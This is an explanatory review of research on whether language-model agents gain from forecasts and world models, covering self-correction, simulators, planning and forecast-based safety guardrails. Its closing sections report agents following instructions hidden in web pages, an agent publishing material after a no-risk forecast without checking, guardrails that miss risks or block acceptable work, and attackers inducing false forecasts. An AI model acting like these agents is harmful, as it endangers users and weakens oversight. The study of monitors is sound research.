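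The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Chen and Chen didn't test the same decisions with longer and shorter histories. Their prompts included only the last ten steps, so the recalled notes may have restored observations that had dropped out of the prompt. In that case, part of the notes' benefit came from extra memory and not from restating information the scorer already had. The four-game difference between recalled notes and forecasts could be due to chance, and Gemma gained only two games from recalled notes.

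The study tested three open models on single-step forecasts in only one predictable environment. Two of the models played whole games once each. Qwen ran with its extended reasoning switched off, and a model that reasons at length before acting might recall the same facts without writing a forecast. The results could also differ on websites.

### The same doubt about training

Training a model to predict its environment can also make it a better agent, as it did for Qwen-AgentWorld. The usual explanation is that the model learns how the environment works. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by training models on deliberately wrong predictions.

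Researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B to predict the next observation in ALFWorld. One version was rewarded when its prediction was close in meaning to the true observation. A second was rewarded for matching a real observation from a different moment, and a third was rewarded by coin flip, regardless of what it wrote. The table shows how the models then performed when the prompt listed the possible actions.

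| Training | Correct predictions | Tasks solved per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts | Steps spent repeating a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% | 24.7% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% | 3.3% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% | 2.1% |
| Coin flips | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% | 1.9% |

Training on true observations gave the best result on a single attempt, so their content contributed. But training on coin flips produced almost three-quarters of that gain, and training on mismatched observations produced nearly all of it, even though it made the model's predictions much worse. Without the list of actions, true observations did worst of the three, solving 52.9% of tasks at least once, compared with 74.1% for coin flips.

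All the trained models considered more alternatives in their reasoning, got stuck in loops less often, and issued more actions that worked. Before training, 63% of the model's steps led to no action, and the three kinds of training cut this to between 14% and 20%. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to use the game's commands. A stronger model that already issues valid commands might benefit less from coin flips and more from true observations.

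In one game where the task was to heat an apple, the model trained on mismatched observations predicted that the microwave wouldn't work because the apple wasn't inside, then used the microwave anyway and succeeded. Across 710 fixed decisions, the models trained on true and mismatched observations made very different predictions but chose similar actions. These models seem to have made little use of their predictions to choose actions. Chen and Chen's scorers, by contrast, had a forecast in the prompt and followed it even when it was wrong.

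The pattern was similar in ScienceWorld. On VisualWebArena, coin-flip training raised the number of tasks solved at least once from 70 to 80 out of 201, but Che and colleagues didn't train a model on true observations there for comparison. They also cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes in which models that had learned to represent the cube more accurately gained more from later training. Learning to predict can therefore help, but an improvement after training to predict doesn't show that better prediction caused it.

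### When a model reviews its own work

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had already found a similar problem in *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model reviews its own answer without new information. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, they asked models to criticise their answers and try again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When GPT-3.5 had that help, its accuracy on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7%.

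These models are long out of date, but the trade-off behind the result still applies. Let $A$ be the share of first answers that are right, $R$ the share of wrong answers that a review corrects and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$(1-A)\,R - A\,H$.

If a review corrects 40% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 13 points, while one that starts at 95% loses almost 3. The formula behind this example comes from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), which tested 29 open models. Review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. An agent that rewrites its actions faces the same trade-off, because a reviewer that often improves a weak agent's choices may make a strong agent's choices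 worse.

Newer models can correct themselves well when an answer is easy to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check against the stated conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% after it reviewed its answers, and across the five models, reviewing changed a right answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1% of cases. On other reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, that rate reached 13.25%, and the gains were usually smaller.

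Some apparent corrections only fix an answer's format. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a model called Hy3 scored 27.5 points higher on a general-knowledge test after reviewing its answers, but no answer changed among those the marking program could read both before and after the review.

Review has also worked on some very hard problems. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write a proof, list its errors, revise it and accept it only after five checks in a row found no errors. With any of three leading models, this solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The same models scored only 21% to 38% when the best of 32 attempts was picked. The model had no tools or outside feedback, but a proof contains everything needed to check it. The web-shop agent can't check its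 forecast for "Cancel" from the page alone.

A model may also know enough to catch an error and still miss it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical errors in a user's message and in a model's own answer. Fourteen models without built-in reasoning were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the error was in their own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference, which supports the idea that extra text can bring out unused knowledge. However, when Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and presented them as a user's, models caught only 4% to 11% of them.

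Having a different model check the work helps, but different models can miss the same errors. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, used three versions of one model to write and check proofs, and won a gold medal at the 2026 Olympiad with 30 of 42 points. In an earlier test on 30 problems, doubling one version's attempts raised the score of its best proofs from 135 to 139 out of 210. Using about the same computation for a second version instead raised it to 159. But at the Olympiad, both the system's own checkers and a separate panel of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave two flawed proofs more credit than the official graders did.

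Facts from outside the models avoid this problem. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) compared kinds of feedback for small models repairing their own programs. Showing a model its failed code again didn't help, but adding facts about what happened when the code ran did.

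## Do agents make good use of accurate forecasts?

An agent chooses better when researchers show it the true outcome of every candidate action. An agent with a good simulator must also decide when to use it, what to simulate and how to use the result. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* by giving agents an exact copy of their environment to use as a simulator. Most of the agents did slightly worse with it than without it.

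### An exact simulator on request

At each turn, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to take it in the real environment or try it in a simulator. The simulator runs the action in a copy of the current state and returns up to three images of the result. Real and simulated results go into the same history. Qian and colleagues give the example of an agent trapped in a room. It simulates breaking down the door and crawling through a vent, learns that the door is too strong, and leaves through the vent.

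They ran each agent in three modes:

- *Unavailable*: the instructions don't mention a simulator.
- *Optional*: the agent may use the simulator whenever it wants.
- *Compulsory*: the instructions tell the agent to simulate its actions before taking them.

The agents had four tasks. In a picture version of FrozenLake, the agent must cross ice without falling into a hole. In Navigation, it looks for an object in a simulated home. In PrimitiveSkill, it moves blocks with a robot arm. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

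The models also answered multiple-choice questions about photographs, such as whether a chair had moved between two pictures. A photograph has no environment to copy, so a video model, Wan2.1, produced the forecasts from the agent's written requests, and those forecasts could be wrong.

### What the agents did with it

The table covers all four agent tasks. The published percentages imply 684 attempts per model in each mode. "Use" is the share of attempts in which the agent called the optional simulator at least once.

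| Model | Use | Success, unavailable | Success, optional | Success, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
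| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Llama-4-Maverick lost 8 points with optional access to simulation, and GPT-5-mini lost 25 when simulation was compulsory, both more than the 5% maximum given in the paper's abstract. Only the two GPT-5 models improved on average with optional access, by one or two points. GPT-5's gains came mostly from the two games in which a single move can ruin an attempt. Its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in FrozenLake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban, but fell from 74% to 71% in Navigation.

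On the visual questions, GPT-5 never called the video model. GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and the two smaller Qwen models called it on fewer than 1% of questions, and the Llama models called it on more than a third. Having the option to call it changed no model's average accuracy by more than one point.

Qian and colleagues also tried encouraging agents to use the simulator by simplifying the instructions and keeping only examples that used it. This made almost no difference. In PrimitiveSkill, simulator use rose from 12.9% to 13.7% for GPT-4o and fell from 7.4% to 7.2% for GPT-5.

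### Other reasons for the losses

The agents had good reason to discount the simulator because their instructions described its output as "predictive, not authoritative", even though its output was exact in the four agent tasks.

In the published procedure, simulations also count toward each attempt's limit of 15 turns, just as real actions do. Qian and colleagues conclude that the number of steps wasn't a main cause of the losses. But when simulation was compulsory, every model's attempts became longer, and GPT-5-mini's average rose from 7.2 turns to 13.3. Some agents may therefore have run out of turns before they could use what they had learned. FrozenLake is short enough for the limit to matter less, and there GPT-5 did best of all with compulsory simulation, succeeding 91% of the time.

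The abstract also reports that agents misused about 15% of forecasts. This seems to be the share of attempts that succeeded without access to the simulator but failed with it, which is 14% across the nine models. Another 11% changed from failure to success. Many of these changes can't be due to forecasts. Qwen2.5-VL-72B called the simulator in only one of 300 Navigation attempts, yet 31% of its results in that task differed with and without access. The longer instructions or ordinary variation between runs must have caused nearly all of those differences.

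The evidence that forecasts themselves did harm is stronger for Llama-4-Maverick, which used the simulator in almost every attempt. Qian and colleagues also found that agents succeeded less often when they called the simulator more, but that doesn't show the calls caused the failures. Agents have more reason to simulate when a task is difficult, and more turns to do so when an attempt is going badly.

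### How an accurate forecast goes to waste

Qian and colleagues sort the failures by whether the agent went wrong in asking for a forecast, interpreting it or acting on it. The first two examples below are invented but use tasks from their study.

With visual questions, the typical problem was that the agent gave the video model an unclear request. For example, to work out whether a chair moved left or right between two photographs, an agent requests a video of "the chair moving". The request doesn't specify a direction or a fixed camera, so the video could match either answer and leaves the agent more confused than before.

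An agent can also ask the simulator a question that is clear but too narrow. Qian and colleagues found that agents often used the simulator to confirm a single guess. If that guess is wrong, a video model can still produce a convincing picture of it. The researchers suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing each with the photographs.

An agent can mistake a simulated action for a real one. The robot-arm task gives the positions of two cubes but not their colours. An agent simulates picking up the first cube, and the simulation shows that it is red. The agent then tells the real arm to put down a cube that the arm isn't holding. The instructions for compulsory mode repeatedly warn that simulated actions have no effect on the real environment.

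When simulation was compulsory, GPT-4o-mini simulated in an average of 13.9 of 14.7 turns per Navigation attempt. It rarely moved, and its success rate fell from 26% to 5%. Repeated planning and loops like this were the main problems in the agent tasks.

The frequency of each type of failure is less certain. GPT-4o did most of the classification, and its labels for the main cause matched human labels in 49 of 60 cases. The number of failures it classified, 7,126, is also close to the total number of results that changed from right to wrong, so these failures appear to include cases in which the agent never called the simulator.

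Qian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 531 successful examples, some of which used the simulator. Its success rate in FrozenLake rose from 45% to 48%, but its accuracy on visual questions left out of the training fell from 54% to 53%.

### Acting without checking the current state

An agent can also ignore accurate information about the present. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, using 50 planning tasks that included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. The models read each task in ordinary language. A hidden version in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, defined exactly what each action required and changed, so a program could check every step.

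The models either wrote a complete plan (*offline*) or acted one step at a time and could request the current state at any point (*online*). An action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt, and the models were told this.

Online agents made a fresh check of the state before only 7.3% of their actions. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent acted, it never checked the state. About two-thirds of attempts at solvable tasks ended with an impossible action. The best online agent, GPT-4o with ReAct, solved 40% of the solvable tasks, whereas the same model solved 77.5% offline when it reasoned step by step before writing the plan.

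Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think this drop occurred because the agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan. The environment didn't force the drop, since an online agent could have read the whole task, written a complete plan and then carried it out. The lack of checking doesn't fully explain it either, because an offline planner can't check anything.

Methods that used more computation didn't reliably help. The success rates here are averages over the four models, calculated from the published results for the 40 solvable tasks.

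| Method | Tokens per attempt | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, plan written directly | 1,500 | 35.0% |
| Offline, step-by-step reasoning first | 4,300 | 47.5% |
| Offline, drafting and self-criticism | 7,100 | 34.4% |
| Offline, Tree-of-Thought search | 32,300 | 27.5% |
| Online, ReAct | 25,600 | 23.1% |
| Online, ReAct with a critic | 45,100 | 19.4% |

The critic was the same model reading the same history, and it couldn't check the state directly. It barely reduced the number of impossible actions, but its rejections used up so many of the agent's limited calls that 15% of attempts ran out, compared with 0.6% for ReAct alone. With only 40 solvable tasks, no difference between a method and its baseline was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

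Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible. In one type of delivery task, for example, the destination city had no truck. The models recognised that a task was impossible in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%), and wrongly declared a solvable task impossible once in 1,440 attempts. An agent that rarely recognises impossible tasks will keep choosing among bad candidates when it should stop.

### Why true outcomes helped in other experiments

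These results are compatible with the gains from true next observations, because in those experiments the researchers handled most of the steps an agent would otherwise handle itself. The scorer in Chen and Chen's test was given every outcome, and the candidates always included a good action. It didn't have to decide what to ask, remember which result belonged to which action or decide when to stop simulating.

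Accuracy depended heavily on where the information was placed. When Chen and Chen put true observations beside the wrong candidates, accuracy fell by 10.8 to 11.5 points, slightly more than correct placement had raised it. Qian and colleagues' agents had to match observations to candidates themselves, from a history that mixed simulated and real results.

True outcomes also gave the agent information it might not have thought to request. When the best move was to visit or open a place the agent hadn't yet seen, they raised accuracy by 18 to 21 points. An agent that has to request each forecast gets this benefit only if it asks about the right place.

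Suppose the web-shop agent has an exact copy of the shop. If a program simulates every candidate action, the agent reads that the first "Cancel" button cancels the kettle order and the second cancels the lamp order, so the choice is easy. If the agent has to request each simulation, it may be so sure that the first button opens a confirmation page that it clicks without simulating.

The difference can be written as a simple formula. Let $G$ be the gain in success when an agent has the decisive forecast and uses it correctly. Let $p$ be the chance that it asks for that forecast, $r$ the chance that it then uses it correctly, and $C$ the loss from wasted turns and confusion. The overall gain is

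$prG - C$.

With invented values of $G = 10$ points, $p = 0.3$ and $r = 0.7$, the forecasts add 2.1 points to the agent's score. If simulating lowers its score by $C = 3$ points, the agent does worse overall. When researchers supply every outcome, $p$ is 1 and $C$ is small.

Supplying every outcome doesn't guarantee better results over a whole task. In Chen and Chen's full games, Gemma won no more often when given the true next observations than as a reactive agent. Chen and Chen used different models and tasks from Qian and colleagues, so a direct test would give the same agent the same simulator and compare supplying every outcome with supplying only those it requested.

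*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) comes close to testing whether agents make good use of accurate forecasts. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions using a chemistry simulator whose reports could exceed 800,000 characters. The study varied only how the agents received the report. When they received a table of contents instead of the full output, they computed the right value about as often but gave it as their answer less often. Some of the loss in accuracy therefore occurred after the agent had run the right simulation.

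### What newer results change

A model can learn to make much better use of forecasts in a particular game. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a single model that proposes an action, generates an image of the result and continues planning from that image. Researchers trained it on easy versions of four games and tested it on harder ones. In this test it planned five actions at a time before seeing the real state again. They also replaced its predicted images with others:

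| Image after each planned action | Sokoban | Pacman | Maze | Pushing a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agima's own prediction | 40% | 37% | 40% | 18% |
| Blank | 1% | 0% | 8% | 1% |
| Exact | 43% | 81% | 69% | 47% |

Exact images added 29 to 44 points in three of the four games, so Agima could benefit from better forecasts. The collapse with blank images is less informative, because the model had been trained to rely on an image at every step.

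In this test, an image followed every action automatically. A second stage of training, reinforcement learning on Sokoban that rewarded only solving the puzzle, also taught Agima when to look further ahead. Before this stage, Agima had predicted that its first plan would fail in only 32% of the cases where it imagined a second. Afterwards the figure was 100%, so it no longer imagined alternatives to a plan that seemed to work. It also explored alternatives more often at points where a wrong push could make the puzzle unsolvable, without generating more images overall.

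This supports Qian and colleagues' view that using a simulator well depends largely on training, but it doesn't show that the skill carries over to an unfamiliar tool. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about using simulation selectively in visual reasoning, where imagining views for every question wasted computation and sometimes misled the model.

The newest model Qian and colleagues tested was GPT-5, and they left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost. *Train An Imaginative Agent* includes the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only without a simulator, so its results don't show whether current general models would use one better.

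The planning results are more clearly out of date. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and deliberately left out models trained to reason at length. Corrêa (2025) found in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 tasks in a much harder offline test, while the best conventional planning program solved 234. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 block-stacking problems and all 48 problems about carrying objects with grippers. The best models therefore no longer often violate preconditions in offline plans. Both tests required plans rather than step-by-step action, so they don't show whether newer agents check the current state before they act.

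## When should an agent disregard a forecast?

A false forecast can leave an agent worse off than no forecast, so some systems decide case by case whether to show the agent one. WorldEvolver, from *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, hides forecasts that its world model generated with low confidence. Other systems limit how far ahead they simulate, or lower an action's score when forecasts of its outcome disagree. Irreversible actions need further safeguards, because hiding a forecast doesn't stop the agent from acting.

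### One decision in WorldEvolver

WorldEvolver starts with an empty memory and fills it as the agent works, without retraining any model. Each decision has six steps:

1. The agent drafts an action.
2. The program finds the five past actions whose wording is closest to the draft, along with what the environment showed before and after each one.
3. The world model reads these examples and a list of learned rules, then forecasts the next observation.
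4. The program calculates the world model's confidence in the forecast. The agent sees the forecast only if the confidence reaches a threshold.
5. The agent writes its action again, and the program executes it.
6. The program stores the real result and compares it with the forecast. If they differ, a language model may write a new rule, such as "Examining an object does not move it."

The rules cover only things that should stay the same after an action. Each rule has an evidence score that rises or falls with later observations, and the world model no longer receives a rule once its score reaches zero.

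If the agent changes its draft in step 5, the world model also forecasts the new action, but the program uses that forecast only for learning and the agent never reads it. In the web shop, a false forecast could lead the agent to reject "Details" and then click "Cancel" without seeing a forecast for that click.

The confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If the forecast has $n$ tokens and the world model gave the $i$-th token probability $p_i$, then

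$q = \left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n\right)^{1/n} = \exp\left(\dfrac{1}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$.

This score measures how predictable the forecast's wording is, not how likely the forecast is to be true. Many shops ask customers to confirm a cancellation, so a world model could give a very high probability to each word of "A page asks you to confirm". The forecast would score close to 1 even in a shop that cancels immediately.

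Averaging can also hide uncertainty about one decisive word. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.999 and the decisive word has a probability of 0.5, the score is still 0.992. WorldEvolver handles this with very strict thresholds, and values near 0.99999 worked well. But even the strictest threshold lets through a false statement if the model gives every token in it a high enough probability.

With Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google, average confidence in ALFWorld was 0.99, while the forecasts' average word overlap with the true observation was 0.76. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. Confidence was more useful for ranking forecasts. When two forecasts differed in accuracy, the more accurate one had the higher confidence 66% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, compared with 50% for guessing.

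Memory can make this kind of error more likely. In one ALFWorld game, the agent considered taking a soap bottle from a garbage can. The program retrieved a successful attempt to take a different soap bottle from a shelf, and the world model predicted another success, but nothing happened. The retrieved example was relevant, but it didn't show whether this action was possible.

### What WorldEvolver gained

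The researchers tested two language models with two styles of prompt, ReAct and ReflAct. ReflAct has the agent compare its situation with the goal before each action. The same model wrote both the actions and the forecasts. The researchers also tested simplified versions of two earlier methods, RAWM and ITP-I. RAWM retrieves the most similar step from a fixed library, and in ITP-I the world model sets the number of steps to simulate.

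A task counts as a success if the agent completed it in at least one of five attempts. The last row gives the total number of tasks completed, calculated from the percentages.

| Model, prompt and environment | No world model | RAWM | ITP-I | WorldEvolver, no filter | WorldEvolver, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 22.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct, ALFWorld | 26.1% | 20.1% | 23.1% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
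| Gemma-4-26B, ReAct, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 43.3% | 34.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 42.2% | 41.1% | 37.8% | 48.9% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 41.8% | 38.8% | 43.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct, ALFWorld | 50.0% | 42.5% | 30.6% | 44.8% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 57.8% | 60.0% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ReflAct, ScienceWorld | 60.0% | 58.9% | 58.9% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
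| Tasks completed out of 896 | 391 | 351 | 330 | 382 | 409 |

The two earlier methods did worse than the agent with no world model in 15 of 16 comparisons. WorldEvolver with its filter beat that agent in six of eight, including all four with Gemma, but completed only 18 more tasks overall. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in the Gemma comparisons and in all four with GPT-5.4-mini.

The filter improved WorldEvolver in every row, raising its total from slightly below the baseline to slightly above it. This is the study's best evidence for hiding some forecasts, but the filter seems to have hidden very few. Using ReAct in ALFWorld, Gemma saw a forecast at 17,867 of at most 20,100 steps (134 tasks, five attempts per task and 30 steps per attempt), so the filter withheld a forecast on at most about 11% of steps. Part of the improvement may therefore be ordinary variation between runs.

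The results count the best of five attempts, so they are also less relevant to irreversible actions, which allow only one. On the first attempt, the filtered version raised Gemma's success rate in ScienceWorld from 28.9% to 36.7% with ReAct and from 31.1% to 33.3% with ReflAct. In ALFWorld, it lowered the rate from 22.4% to 19.4% with ReAct and made no difference with ReflAct.

Memory improved the forecasts far more than it improved the agent's success rate. With Gemma-4-26B in ScienceWorld, the share of forecasts that exactly matched the next observation rose from 0.4% without memory to 51.6% with it. That share fell to 20.7% when the memory was cleared before each recorded attempt. But clearing it before each task lowered the agent's success rate by only about one point. The drop was probably smaller because the agent kept its memory across the five attempts at a task.

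### Shorter simulations and disagreement between models

WorldEvolver either shows a forecast or hides it. Researchers in reinforcement learning had already developed more gradual ways to limit a forecast's influence.

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner et al., 2019) proposes keeping simulations short. Each simulation starts from a state the agent has visited and runs for only a few steps, so errors have little time to accumulate. On simulated movement tasks, agents trained this way learned from much less real experience than agents without a model and eventually performed about as well.

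In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua and colleagues trained several networks to predict the same environment. Their predictions tend to differ more where they have less data. The planner averaged each plan's reward over simulations from all the networks, so a plan that worked in only one of them scored poorly. On one running task, the method needed about an eighth as much experience as a leading method without a model. *Reflect-then-Plan* extends this approach by updating its uncertainty about the environment as real observations arrive, then averaging over the remaining possibilities when it plans.

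A web agent could apply the same idea by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from an action's average rating. If $m(a)$ is the average rating for action $a$, $s(a)$ is the standard deviation of its ratings and $\kappa$ sets the size of the penalty, the new score is

$m(a) - \kappa\, s(a)$.

In the earlier WebDreamer example, "Cancel" had ratings of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1, and "Details" had four ratings of 0.5. "Cancel" has the higher average, 0.75, but its ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25. With $\kappa = 1.5$, the penalty lowers the score of "Cancel" to 0.375 and leaves "Details" at 0.5, so the agent reads the details page first. The penalty also counteracts part of the optimizer's curse, because an action with widely varying ratings is more likely to win by luck.

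This works only if the forecasts disagree. If every forecast for "Cancel" described a confirmation page, all the ratings might be 0.5 and there would be no disagreement to penalise. Models that learned from the same websites can share a false belief, just as independently written programs can share an error.

*DreamPhase* combines a filter for unsafe branches with a score that accounts for uncertainty. The filter is stricter than a penalty because no predicted benefit can outweigh it. Irreversible actions fell about fivefold in both ALFWorld and WebShop. But most of the WebShop reduction came from making fewer real calls, which fell by about three-quarters. The share of those calls that were irreversible fell by about 20% at most.

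### Choosing how far ahead to look

An agent can also decide at each step how much simulation it needs. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose a horizon $K$ between zero and a fixed maximum. When $K$ is zero, the agent acts without a forecast. Otherwise, it simulates $K$ steps, considers what might go wrong, and chooses a real action.

In the version without extra training for the agent, the language model picks $K$ from the task and the current state. In the trained version, a small added component picks it. Recordings of expert play show which action the expert took but not how far ahead to look, so Liu and colleagues first had to create labels. For each recorded step, they chose the value of $k$ that maximises

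$\ln p(a^* \mid s, \tau_k) - \lambda k$,

where $s$ is the state, $a^*$ is the expert's action, $\tau_k$ is a simulated path of $k$ steps and $\lambda$ is a penalty for each step. The label is thus the horizon that makes the expert's choice most likely, unless a shorter one does nearly as well. After training on these labels, the agent practised through reinforcement learning, with a small deduction from its reward for every simulated step.

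With Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, the version without extra training succeeded on 41.4% of tasks, compared with 19.3% for ReAct. The trained version reached 88.6%, compared with 70.7% for a model trained only to imitate the expert. Longer simulations contained more false facts, but the success rate rose as simulations lengthened to three steps, then declined. Choosing the simulation length at each step gave better results than any fixed length and used less computation. It also gave better results than choosing the length at random.

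Most of the trained version's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Without that stage, it succeeded on 71.4% of tasks, about the same as imitation alone. Liu and colleagues didn't test the same reinforcement learning without forecasts, so they can't separate the benefit of choosing how far ahead to forecast from the benefit of the extra training.

ITP-I, which did badly in the WorldEvolver study, is an adaptation of the version without extra training. Liu and colleagues had trained their world model on each environment, but the WorldEvolver study used an untrained one. Choosing how far ahead to simulate may therefore help only when the world model is already fairly accurate. It also can't prevent harm on the first step, such as an immediate cancellation.

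### Using forecasts to block risky actions

A *guardrail* is a separate check that can stop an agent's action before it takes effect. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecast-based guardrail for agents that operate computers. The system turns a written safety policy into a list of rules. For each proposed action, a world model predicts the immediate change on the screen and the longer-term effect on the task, then lists any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the system sends the agent an explanation and prompts it to revise its plan and propose a new action.

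The longer-term forecast is meant for actions that look harmless at first. For example, an agent setting up a project might change the computer's main version of Python. The project would run, but other software that depends on the old version could break, and repairing the damage might require reinstalling the system.

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o as the agent and Qwen3-Max as the world model. OS-Harm tests agents on computer tasks with safety risks, and WASP tests whether web agents follow instructions hidden in web pages.

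| Test | Measure | No guardrail | SafePred |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm, 100 tasks | Followed the safety policy | 87 | 99 |
| OS-Harm, 100 tasks | Completed | 22 | 35 |
| WASP, 84 tasks | Followed the safety policy | 46 | 82 |
| WASP, 84 tasks | Completed | 53 | 82 |

The agent still broke the policy on three tasks in total. SafePred did less well in a test on individual steps. It labelled recorded WASP steps as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy, and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. Chen and colleagues don't report how many unsafe steps it missed, but we can calculate a minimum. SafePred was wrong on 9.4% of all steps, and false alarms made up at most 4.5% of all steps, so at least 4.9% were unsafe steps that it labelled safe. If a fifth of the steps were unsafe, it missed 29% of them.

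The evidence for the longer-term forecasts comes from few tasks. On the 44 OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks, SafePred raised the number in which the agent followed the policy from 41 to 44. The published completion rate for these tasks is 35%, but this appears to be the rate for all 100 tasks. If so, 24 of the 35 completed tasks had immediate risks, and the agent completed 11 of the 44 with delayed risks, only one more than without a guardrail.

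Weaker world models blocked too many actions. With the four worst-performing models, the agent followed the policy on 92% to 94% of OS-Harm tasks but completed only 19% to 24% of them, about the same share as without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that models without special training often misclassified reasonable exploration as a serious risk.

Newer agents have had mixed results. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared three arrangements, in which the agent had no forecasts, could ask for one, or had to pass a forecast-based check before its actions took effect. The table gives scores out of 100 on office-style digital tasks. The safety score covers limits on the use of tools and data, and the completion score gives credit for partial success.

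| Agent | Safety: none | Safety: optional | Safety: compulsory | Completion: none | Completion: optional | Completion: compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

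Compulsory checks improved safety for all four agents, but used 6.3 times as many tokens, and three of the agents completed fewer tasks. In simulated household tasks, the checks raised the share of attempts that were both successful and confirmed safe from 20% to 33% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three agents.

Optional forecasts had less effect on safety. Agents asked for one in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and usually changed their action afterwards, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. Some agents treated a forecast of no risk as confirmation, and one published material immediately after such a forecast without further checks.

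Zhao and colleagues also tested whether world models could recognise risky actions in recorded attempts. The models often scored high accuracy while missing many risks, because most actions are safe. Suppose 10 of 100 actions are risky, and a guardrail catches three of them and raises one false alarm. Its accuracy is 92%, yet it has missed seven of the ten risks. The models also tended to miss more risks when they had to predict further ahead. Attackers can make this worse by inducing wrong forecasts, as Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) show in *False Prophets*.

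To find out which part of the feedback mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered what the compulsory check told Qwen3.5-27B:

| Feedback | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated text in place of the explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Safe and risky verdicts reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Result of really running the action in a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

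The reversed check had the highest safety score because it blocked so many acceptable actions that the agent did very little. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without a completion score.

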